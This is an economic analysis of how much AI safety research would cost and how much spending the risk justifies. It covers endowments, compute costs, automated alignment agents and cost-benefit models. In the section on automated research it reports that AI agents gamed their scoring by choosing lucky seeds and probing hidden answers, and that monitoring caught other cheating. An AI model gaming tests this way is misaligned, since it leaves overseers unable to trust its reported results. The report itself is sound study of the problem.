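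A government laboratory costs more. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, which comes to at most £660,000 (about $880,000) each. That figure overstates the cost of a researcher, because the budget also covers policy staff and outside grants. But it may well leave out much of the cost of computing, since the institute has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion.

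### Rising pay and computing bills

The formulas so far hold costs constant after inflation. If the cost of a researcher instead rises by a real rate g each year, starting from A in the first year, they become

PV = A × [1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^T] ÷ (r − g)

endowment = A ÷ (r − g)

Rising pay adds far more to the cost of a permanent endowment than to the cost of a thirty-year fund. If pay rises 2 percent a year, the original thirty-year fund would have to be 29 percent larger, at $7.6 billion, and the endowment would have to triple to $30 billion. If pay rises as fast as the investments grow, the thirty-year fund would cost $8.7 billion, but no finite endowment would be large enough. Pay doesn't have to rise every year, though. Redwood's two best-paid researchers earned almost exactly the same in 2024 as in 2023.

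Computing can affect the total cost more than pay does, but theory needs little of it. MIRI's 2026 research budget, for example, has $2.1 million for people and $0.2 million for everything else. Experiments on small, freely available models are also cheap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study that cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees. Running a similar study every month would add $216,000 a year per researcher and raise the thirty-year fund from $8.8 billion to about $13 billion.

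Research on the most capable models requires more computing. By the rough estimate made earlier, Anthropic's safety research used about $0.39 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. If 300 people shared it (the same invented headcount as before), each used computing at a rate of about $2.6 million a year. At $2.5 million of computing per researcher, the programme costs nearly $3 billion a year, 85 percent of it for computing.

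| 1,000 researchers, 3 percent real return | First-year cost | Thirty years | Permanent endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 each | $0.30 billion | $5.9 billion | $10 billion |
| Same, costs rising 2 percent a year | $0.30 billion | $7.6 billion | $30 billion |
| $450,000 each | $0.45 billion | $8.8 billion | $15 billion |
| Same, costs rising 2 percent a year | $0.45 billion | $11.4 billion | $45 billion |
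| $880,000 each (AI Security Institute's budget per technical employee) | $0.88 billion | $17 billion | $29 billion |
| $450,000 plus $2.5 million of computing | $2.95 billion | $58 billion | $98 billion |

Even the last row assumes that computing bills stay flat, while frontier developers' bills have been rising. If the researchers' computing budget started at $2.5 billion and had to grow by 20 percent a year to keep up, thirty years of it would have a present value of about $1.4 trillion, or two years of the four companies' capex. Nobody would plan such a programme, but it shows the limit of the cost claim. A modest sum can pay for decades of theory and small experiments, but not for decades of keeping pace with the frontier.

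Spending too little on computing can also weaken the research. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Money alone isn't enough, because an outside group needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. According to its parent ministry, DSIT (2026), the British institute has access agreements with the major developers, but a private institute with the same budget might not get them.

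### CERN and ITER

Governments have funded scientific programmes for this long before. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, has recently had an annual budget of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 billion Swiss francs, or about $1.5 billion. Funding thirty more years of CERN would take about $29 billion today by the same formula, which is five times the original case and half the heavy-computing case. CERN's 72 years so far would come to $108 billion at its present budget, but the true total is lower because the laboratory started small.

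CERN is also a useful check on the cost per head. It employs about 2,600 people and spends nearly $600,000 a year per employee, including the upkeep of its accelerators. Thousands of visiting physicists also work there but are paid by their own universities. A safety programme that relied on academics in the same way could appear to cost much less than it really did.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how far a long research project can exceed its estimated cost. In 2006, its members expected construction to cost around €5 billion. By the late 2010s the estimate had risen to about €20 billion, and in 2024 the project proposed adding another €5 billion and starting research in 2034. These totals are approximate because members mostly contribute finished parts, which each country prices differently. The total of roughly €25 billion (about $29 billion) is undiscounted,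 so the comparable figure for foundational safety research is the undiscounted $9 billion, or $13.5 billion at $450,000 a researcher.

Most of ITER's overrun came from building a single enormous machine that nobody had built before. A programme of theorists has no such machine, and its sponsors can stop hiring if costs rise. But they can't tell when the work is finished, because foundational safety research has no goal as definite as ITER's, which is to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put in. Thirty years is a guess about how long the money should last, and the problem might still be unsolved at the end of it.

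### What money can't speed up

The formulas treat all researcher-years as interchangeable, which is wrong for foundational work because 30,000 researchers couldn't do in one year what 1,000 could do in thirty. Researchers can't write a proof that uses a new concept until somebody has thought of the concept, and often not until others have tried it and found its flaws. Experiments also depend on the results of earlier experiments.

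A simple model shows what follows. Divide the programme into years of work that must happen in order and years of work that more people can share:

years needed = years in sequence + (other years ÷ increase in staff)

If ten of the thirty years of work must be done sequentially, ten times as many researchers would finish in 10 + 20 ÷ 10 = 12 years. Employing 10,000 people at $300,000 each for the full twelve years would cost about $30 billion in present value, five times the original price, to save 18 years. Another tenfold increase in researchers would cut the time only to 10.2 years. Nobody knows the real split for alignment theory, and it probably differs between agendas, but any sequential part sets a minimum time that adding researchers can't reduce.

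Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, and AI developers have already run into it. As Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Finding new ideas may be even slower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that most progress in AI is incremental and that ideas which change the whole approach arrive years apart. The company sees this as a reason to expect automation to go far, since AI is good at incremental work. For foundational safety research, it is a reason to expect less from automation, because the programme exists largely to find those rare ideas.

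There is a case for starting early, even with a small staff, because later funding cannot make up for lost time on steps that must be done in sequence. Fifty people who begin now can finish some of those steps before a larger programme starts.

### What automated research does to the price

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, provided direct evidence that AI can do some alignment research more cheaply than people. The researchers gave nine AI agents the open problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong, without the strong model copying the mistakes. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

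Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing for their experiments.

The human and agent efforts cost about the same. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, which at $150 an hour is $16,800 before computing costs. The agents worked seven times as many hours at a seventh of the hourly cost. On this problem, they achieved far more per dollar.

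How far that carries over is much less certain:

- On new tasks the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. Another of the agents' best methods made coding worse.
- When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that their scoring was too simple.
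- The agents gamed the test. Some picked lucky random starting points, and some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and patching the test led to new ones.
- People chose the problem and built the scoring, and that work isn't in the $18,000.

Anthropic chose this problem because it was unusually easy to automate, with one objective score to raise. It acknowledges that most alignment problems aren't like that.

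The August study by Chen and colleagues partly addresses the doubt about narrowness. Their agents tackled ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on small models. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

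Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. That figure leaves out the chips used for training, so it doesn't show that the price has fallen from $22 since April. A full run of five agents for 48 hours would cost $960 in fees, less than one human researcher's eight-hour day at $150 an hour. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

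The human researchers in that comparison were at a disadvantage because they submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while the agents could try again roughly 150 times. The best of 150 noisy scores will also tend to overstate how well a method works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Perhaps more impressive is a trial in which a weaker Claude model trained an early version of a stronger one. That training closed 65 percent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The trial is closer to real use than anything in the April study, but it covers only the ten failures that the agents were trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the gains survive heavy further training.

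Cheating was rarer this time, at 39 of 1,601 attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitoring caught most of it, but doesn't assume the same monitoring will work on future models. A less honest agent would make automated research more expensive, since people would have to check more of it by hand.

If half the work in a thirty-year programme has a score that agents can raise, and they do that half for $22 an hour instead of $150, the yearly cost falls from $300 million to $172 million and the thirty-year fund from $5.9 billion to $3.4 billion. Even if the agents cost nothing, the fund would be $2.9 billion, because the other half of the work would cost the same as before.

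For foundational research, half is surely too generous at present. There is no benchmark for a better theory of what it means for a system to have goals, and an agent can't run 150 experiments on a question that nobody has made precise. Even in applied work, experiments may not stay so short and small. Chen and colleagues point out that theirs take half an hour on one chip, but harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. They worry that safety research will then improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

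Relying on agents also changes what a programme spends its money on. One agent working around the clock at $22 an hour costs $193,000 a year, nearly all of it for computing and fees to an AI company. The theorists' budget, which used to consist of salaries, starts to depend on the price of frontier models and on their makers' willingness to sell access.

### An endowment or spending now

An endowment makes sense only if there will be decades in which to use it, and forecasters disagree about this by more than twenty years. Anthropic expects that in 2027, if the present trend holds, AI systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks. Jack Clark, one of its founders, put the chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 percent, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. By contrast, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*,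 a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute defines this demandingly, as AI that beats nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical job. Clark and the panel were forecasting different events, but either event could end the period in which human researchers' work on the problem still matters.

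A donor with $10 billion at the end of 2026 could create a permanent endowment that pays $300 million a year. By the end of 2028, when Clark thinks the crucial step will probably have happened, the endowment would have paid out $600 million and the original $10 billion would be unspent. Spending everything over those two years would instead allow $5.2 billion a year. Spending it evenly until 2050 would allow $590 million a year, almost twice what the endowment pays.

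Uncertainty about the date can go into the formula directly. If each year brings a chance p that the programme stops being useful, the expected present cost of running it until then is

A × (1 − p) ÷ (r + p)

Clark's 60 percent is equivalent to about 30 percent a year, which lowers the expected cost of the $300 million programme to $0.64 billion. A 50 percent chance by 2050 is equivalent to a little under 3 percent a year, which gives an expected cost of about $5 billion. Someone who believes the short forecast should set aside far less or, better, employ many more people now, if enough good ones exist. Even on the long forecast, half of a permanent endowment pays for years in which the programme will probably have ended.

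Even if timelines are short, donors may have reason to save some of their money. If automated researchers keep improving, a dollar of computing may buy much more safety research in 2028 than it does today, which somewhat strengthens Hanson's argument for waiting. But waiting helps only if there is enough time to use these agents after they become good and before AI systems become dangerous. That period could be short or might not exist, and forecasters disagree about its length.

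Large automated experiments can be delayed with less harm than theory that has to proceed in order, because theory of that kind is limited mainly by time. A fixed-term fund suits this mixture better than a permanent endowment because its trustees can speed up spending. Five years into the original thirty-year plan, they would still hold about $5.2 billion of their $5.9 billion.

Organizations funded for decades would also need the freedom to change course. MIRI, which published the *Agent Foundations* agenda in 2014, worked mainly on technical research until about 2022. It now puts most of its effort into warning the public and working out how governments could halt the race to superintelligence, and does only a little technical alignment research. Terms that tied thirty years of funding to the 2014 agenda would have prevented that change, whether or not the change was wise. MIRI aims to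 hold two years of expenses in reserve, about $16 million.

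## How much spending the risk would justify

Thirty years of foundational research would cost between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars a year. Whether that is worth spending depends on how much it is worth to lower the risk from AI. Several economists have approached this question with the method governments use to decide whether to rebuild a dangerous road.

### The price of a small risk

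The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks of death, not from what someone would pay to avoid certain death. Suppose 10,000 people each face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million.

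Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of death, or they can look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

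If a life is valued at $10 million, a person would pay 1 percent of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. That is more than a year's US GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it protects all of someone's remaining life, perhaps 40 years. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person, which is roughly where the 5 percent figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* comes from. Because this is willingness to pay, it is the most that people should spend, and only if the money removes the entire risk.

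The method also extrapolates from wage studies, which measure risks of around 1 in 10,000, to a 1 percent risk, which is a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the larger one.

### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, deals with this difficulty by making each further sacrifice hurt more. In his model, a typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and mitigation, x, which means anything that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. At the end of a period of several years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximize

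u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c now, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β shrinks V a little because it lies in the future.

At the best choice, the last dollar does equal good on either side:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction a person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of what it protects. Multiplying both sides by x and rearranging gives the main result. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, then

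s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is in years of consumption, and since Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, $10 million is about 180 years' worth. For a rough answer, Jones takes a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP on mitigation could therefore be optimal. An elasticity of 0.01 sounds very cautious, since it means that doubling all spending on mitigation would lower a 1 percent risk only to 0.993 percent.

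The person in the model is selfish and puts no value on future generations. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* places the model in a line of work on growth and safety that includes earlier papers by Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In those papers, societies shift resources towards safety as they grow richer, provided that the value of extra consumption falls quickly.

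### The calibration and its results

The rough formula treats the elasticity as fixed, though it depends on how much people already spend. For the full calculation, Jones specifies how risk responds to money. At the baseline, half of the 1 percent risk is beyond anyone's power to remove. Spending one entire year's GDP halves the other half, and spending a second year's GDP halves what is left of it:

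remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years of GDP spent)

The danger comes after ten years, and a person whose consumption has fallen by half values an extra dollar four times as much. To allow for uncertainty, Jones also solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
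| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5–20 |

The optimal baseline budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
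|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
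| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can mean a smaller budget. If spending one year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, people would spend less than at the baseline, because they would sooner reach the point where little is left to remove.

Across the simulations, the mean optimal budget is 8.1 percent of GDP. The optimal budget is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of runs, zero in 33.1 percent, and between zero and 1 percent in the remaining 1.8 percent. The mean rises to 18.4 percent of GDP with one future generation included, and to 20.7 percent with risks of up to 10 percent.

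The percentages of runs depend on the ranges Jones chose and aren't evidence about the world. Jones made every risk between 0 and 2 percent equally likely, so there is only a one-in-twenty chance that the risk is below 0.1 percent. Someone who thinks the risk could as easily be one in 100,000 as one in 100 would draw many more small risks and get many more zeros.

### When the best budget is zero

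Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it gains. Jones reduces this to a test that needs only three numbers. The optimal budget is zero if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, or 0.5. The number of years is 10. Willingness to pay is what people would give to eliminate all the removable risk. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the danger comes, so a life worth $10 million today is worth $7.5 million by then, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Half a percent of 120 years is 0.6 of a year. The test gives

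0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

which is above 1, so people should spend. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, willingness to pay falls to 0.06 and the result to 0.3, so they should spend nothing.

Between these two cases, the justified budget changes abruptly. Jones's full equation gives a budget of zero when the risk is below about 0.24 percent, 2.7 percent of GDP when the risk is 0.3 percent, and the table's 8.3 percent of GDP when the risk is 0.5 percent. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to distinguish 0.2 percent from 0.5 percent.

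### A mistake about time

The baseline budget of 15.8 percent of GDP a year can't be right, because it is more than people would be willing to pay. They would give at most 60 percent of one year's GDP, or 6 percent a year for a decade, to eliminate all the removable risk. Over ten years, the baseline budget would total 158 percent of a year's GDP and eliminate only two thirds of that risk.

The discrepancy comes from the 10 in the test. Ten years of spending buy ten times as much protection as one year, but the calibration includes only one year's cost. Under the baseline assumptions, spending one year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each.

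Counting all ten years of cost reduces the 3 to 0.3 and the optimal baseline budget to zero. It also reduces the rough 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent, because 180 years of consumption is only 18 decades' worth. By a rough recalculation, the optimal budget would be zero in about five in six of the simulations, instead of one in three.

The correction doesn't invalidate the model. Since the risk enters the equation only as a multiplier, ten times the risk makes up for ten times the cost. The 15.8 percent is therefore the right budget for a 10 percent risk, and the 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. Risks of 5 and 10 percent were the median answers that AI researchers gave, depending on the wording of the question, in a large survey that Jones cites, although the survey didn't ask about the next ten years alone. People who believe the risk is that high within a decade can still use Jones's large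 numbers, but people who put it at 1 percent can do so only if they think spending reduces the risk more effectively than the baseline assumes or if they also care about people beyond themselves. With one future generation included, a 1 percent risk justifies spending 2.7 percent of GDP.

These figures come from the March 2025 version, but Jones gave the same results in a January 2026 interview (Gilson 2026), citing the mean of slightly more than 8 percent, the zeros in about a third of cases, and a minimum of 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The corrected rough formula gives about $56 billion a year for the United States, which is still at least 30 times what outside funders worldwide expect to commit in 2026.

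### Effectiveness and the meaning of mitigation

Jones has sources for the value of life and the range of risks, but not for the effectiveness of spending. He says an elasticity of 0.01 "seems plausible", and his baseline for the share of risk that spending a year's GDP would remove is a guess, with a range from nothing to nearly everything. No society has ever spent a year's income on making AI safe, so there are no data on how much risk that would remove.

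Mitigation in the model also covers much more than research, so 1 percent of GDP should not be read as a research budget. Jones's guiding example is Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly in lost output because people stayed at home. The equivalent for AI would be slower development and the benefits people would miss while they waited. Jones also worries about criminals who use AI to design a virus, and vaccines or better ventilation would lower that risk without any alignment research. At $450,000 per researcher, 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion, would employ almost 690,000 safety researchers, far more than could do the work.

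The Covid comparison only loosely supports spending large sums. Jones says there is little sense that the 4 percent of GDP lost was the best amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP, seven times what it actually lost, to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, calls the case for significant investment "incontrovertible" but notes that Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending. She suggests that national governments pay in proportion to their GDP. This raises a free-rider problem, because a country that pays nothing gets the same protection as one that pays its share. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a similar position, since each expects the others to race whether or not it slows down.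 Jones has suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

Chevalier also estimated the value of a life from what society spends on defence against asteroids, and got about $750,000, according to Gans in *i think we will be ok*. With that figure, the corrected rough formula gives only about $4 billion a year for the United States, two to three times the outside funding expected worldwide in 2026. The asteroid figure may be too low, though, because a government may neglect a danger without having weighed it against the value of its citizens' lives.

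### Willingness to pay for a safe future

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much larger numbers because they instead calculate what share of consumption people would give up, every year and forever, to be certain that AI won't kill everyone. In their model, AI surpasses people at every economically valuable task and takes over the important decisions, after which the economy grows by 5 to 40 percent a year. The AI's goals may be wrong from the start, in which case everyone dies immediately, or right at first but impossible to correct when circumstances change, in which case everyone dies fifty years later.

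If each failure has a probability of 1 percent, people would give up at least 10 percent of their consumption. The exact share ranges from 12 to 98 percent, depending on how fast the economy grows and how much people care about the future. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, it is 25 percent.

These shares are ceilings, like Jones's 60 percent of a year's GDP. They are the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and the model doesn't estimate what removing any of it would cost. The payments would also begin when AI takes over and come out of a fast-growing income. In an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, giving up a quarter of consumption forever means reaching each level of consumption about a year later, which is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a quarter of consumption today.

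The shares are based on a fairly low aversion to risk, under which wellbeing rises without limit as wealth grows. With the aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, people would pay almost everything they have for safety, and they would be better off not building such an AI unless the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28 percent. The spending figures therefore measure only what safety is worth if nobody can stop the technology.

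Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests colossally in AI safety. They cite actual spending of $50 million in 2020, and outside funders expect to commit at least 26 times that in 2026. Even the newer figure is so far below 10 percent of consumption that it hardly affects their argument. However, they offer no evidence that more spending would bring people any closer to the certainty they are paying for.

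### A case that needs only the living

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of things to buy. Their programme for the United States would run for ten years, cost less than $400 billion and reduce the danger from pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. In such a catastrophe, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value these cautiously, at $7 million each, and discount them at 7 percent a year for ten years:

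181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit exceeds the cost, even though the calculation leaves out people in other countries, smaller disasters and future generations. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. If the programme reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which is the preferred estimate, it returns more than twenty times its cost, assuming a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent.

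The result is more reliable than Jones's in one way, because most of the programme consists of projects that already have cost estimates, such as protective equipment and a network to detect new germs in waste water. But the 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The margin also depends on how they value health. At $100,000 for each healthy year of life, a stricter standard, the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost.

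Of the programme's roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, they allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. That is at most $1 billion a year, which is less than outside funders expect to commit in 2026 and less than a three-hundredth of Jones's minimum for the same country. Their figure covers only the projects they could identify, whereas Jones's curve assumes that more spending can always reduce the risk further. By their cautious method, the $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

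Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations on purpose. If the loss of everyone who might ever live counts as overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice today. But voters would remove a government that cut pensions and medical care to build underground refuges. Shulman and Thornley think that policies chosen by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much, and that voters would accept them. Critics reply that this is a false choice, because people can find it especially terrible for their own generation to bring humanity to an end without accepting unlimited sacrifices to prevent it.

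### How much people care about strangers

A later extension of Jones's model covers the middle ground between Jones's selfish person and a government focused on the distant future. In it, people divide their income among their own consumption, foreign aid that saves lives, and AI safety. The amount countries already spend on aid gives some idea of how much they value a stranger's life. AI safety would protect all 8 billion people, and if a country values them as much as the people its aid now saves, the rough estimate of the optimal safety budget rises from 1.8 to 4 percent of GDP.

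This argument is attractive because a government only has to treat the same lives in the same way in two of its budgets, without adopting a new morality. But governments give aid for many reasons, including trade and alliances, so the extension depends on a guess about which part reflects concern for strangers' lives. Consistency could also justify less spending, since a government that cuts its aid, as several did in 2025, can say that it cares less about strangers than was assumed in the model. Because the extension builds on the rough 1.8 percent, the mistake about time affects it too.

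People who are already very altruistic should give to whatever saves the most lives per dollar, whether that is aid or AI safety, and they can make that comparison without using the value of a statistical life.

### The comparison with malaria charities

GiveWell's recommended charities, such as those that fight malaria, can save a life for $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Safety spending that easily passes the American government's test may therefore still be a poor way to save lives compared with giving to these charities.

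Defenders of Jones's approach answer that the $10 million is what people would give up for their own safety, while the $5,000 is the price of helping somebody else. A government deciding whether its citizens should consume less to be safer should therefore use the $10 million. This is a good answer for governments, but it doesn't help a donor who has already decided to give the money away and wants to know where it will do the most good.

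For the donor, the break-even point is easy to find. At $5,000 a life, $10 billion would save 2 million people. If extinction would kill the 8.2 billion now alive, safety research matches that when it cuts the risk by

2 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.024 percentage points

or about one chance in 4,100. The same arithmetic works for other budgets:

| Spending | Lives at $5,000 each | Cut in extinction risk that saves as many |
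|---|---|---|
| Outside funding expected in 2026, $1.3–1.85 billion | 260,000–370,000 | 0.003–0.005 points |
| 1,000 researchers for thirty years, $8.8 billion | 1.8 million | 0.021 points |
| $10 billion | 2 million | 0.024 points |
| 1 percent of US GDP for one year, $310 billion | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| The same for ten years, $3.1 trillion | 620 million | 7.6 points |

The figure in the last row is larger than an entire 1 percent risk. Eliminating such a risk would save 82 million lives on average, worth $410 billion in total at the charities' price. A donor who puts the risk at 1 percent therefore couldn't justify Jones's minimum budget on these terms, even if the research succeeded completely. In practice, the charities couldn't spend $310 billion a year at $5,000 a life either, because they would soon run out of people they could save at that price. The comparison is fairest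 for amounts that both causes could put to use.

Counting years of life instead of lives would raise the break-even cut in risk for safety research, because malaria kills mostly young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Counting even one future generation the size of the present one would halve the break-even cut, to 0.012 percentage points for $10 billion.

Whether safety research saves lives for less money than the charities do depends on how effective it is. Jones's two assumptions about that give opposite answers, though both looked modest when Jones introduced them. On the baseline assumption, $10 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0001 percentage points. That comes to $1.1 million per life saved worldwide, more than 200 times the charities' cost. The other assumption is an elasticity of 0.01. If outside funding is the only mitigation, 1 percent more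 of it costs $13 million to $18.5 million at today's level of spending and lowers a 1 percent risk by 0.0001 percentage points. This saves about 8,200 lives on average, at $1,600 to $2,300 each, which is less than malaria nets cost per life saved. Counting the companies' own safety work as mitigation would raise the cost of research per life.

The post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* skips this step. It turns Jones's results into a target of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States and treats the gap between that target and actual spending as the shortfall. With 2026 funding and a target of 1 percent of GDP, the shortfall would be 170- to 240-fold instead of more than a thousandfold. It would still measure only how far spending is from the optimum on an assumed curve.

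### Objections to small probabilities

At the scale of a whole programme, the probabilities here aren't especially tiny, which matters because many people distrust arguments that multiply a huge loss by a tiny probability. One chance in 4,100 is about twice an American's yearly risk of dying on the road, roughly 1 in 8,000, and people buy safer cars to reduce that risk.

A single donor's gift of $5,000 has to buy one chance in 8.2 billion of preventing extinction, so the donor will almost certainly achieve nothing. The same gift to a malaria charity can be expected to save about one child, and preferring that is not irrational. But if 2 million donors each follow a general rule of ignoring any probability below one in a million, all of them will keep their $5,000, even though together they could have bought the one chance in 4,100. Voters and blood donors face the same problem, and most people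 don't see it as a reason not to vote or give blood.

A more troubling objection is that nobody can check the estimates. Matthews made this complaint, and it applies even to probabilities far larger than his 10⁻¹⁷. No experiment could distinguish a programme that cuts the risk by 0.024 points from one that cuts it by 0.0024, yet the first does as much good as the malaria charities and the second only a tenth as much. People who believe in a programme or are asking for money will tend to choose the higher number.

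As in Lee's argument about uncertain returns, uncertainty about whether spending would work doesn't mean the cause should get nothing. A 10 percent chance that $10 billion would cut the risk by 0.24 points, with no effect otherwise, is equivalent to a cut of 0.024 points, which is just enough to justify the spending. But the calculation also has to include possible harm. Some people in the field believe that others' safety projects have already made matters worse, for instance by speeding up the race to build advanced AI, and one of them fears that $100 billion a year in the wrong hands would do more damage than spending nothing. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the money would raise the risk by 0.24 points, the expected benefit is zero.

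## Whether more money would buy more safety

A small budget is a reason to give only if more money can still do something useful. The neglectedness argument relies on the assumption that funders pick the best projects first, so a field with little money still has good projects left to fund. That was a reasonable guess about AI safety when Critch counted $9 million a year. Outside funders now expect to commit 144 to 206 times as much, so the argument should be reassessed using current figures.

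### What growth does to the next dollar

Suppose the first $1 million spent on a problem buys ten units of progress, the next $10 million buys another ten, and the next $100 million another ten. Each group of projects has room for ten times as much money as the one before and does a tenth as much good per dollar. Results then grow roughly with the logarithm of spending:

results = k × ln(spending)

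Here k measures how well the field turns money into progress. The slope of the curve gives the value of one more dollar:

value of the next dollar = k ÷ spending

When the budget is ten times larger, the next dollar therefore does a tenth as much good. If k hasn't changed since 2017, a dollar given in 2026 does between 1/144 and 1/206 as much good as a dollar given then. Doubling the field cost $9 million in 2017, and the same gain now costs $1.3 billion to $1.85 billion.

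If results grow with the square root of spending, the fall is smaller, but the next dollar still does only 1/12 to 1/14 as much as in 2017. These estimates also depend on the 2017 spending figure. Critch's total for the whole field evidently leaves out the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in March 2017, because that grant is more than three times his total. Including all of it would raise the 2017 base to $39 million and cut the growth in spending to between 33- and 47-fold.

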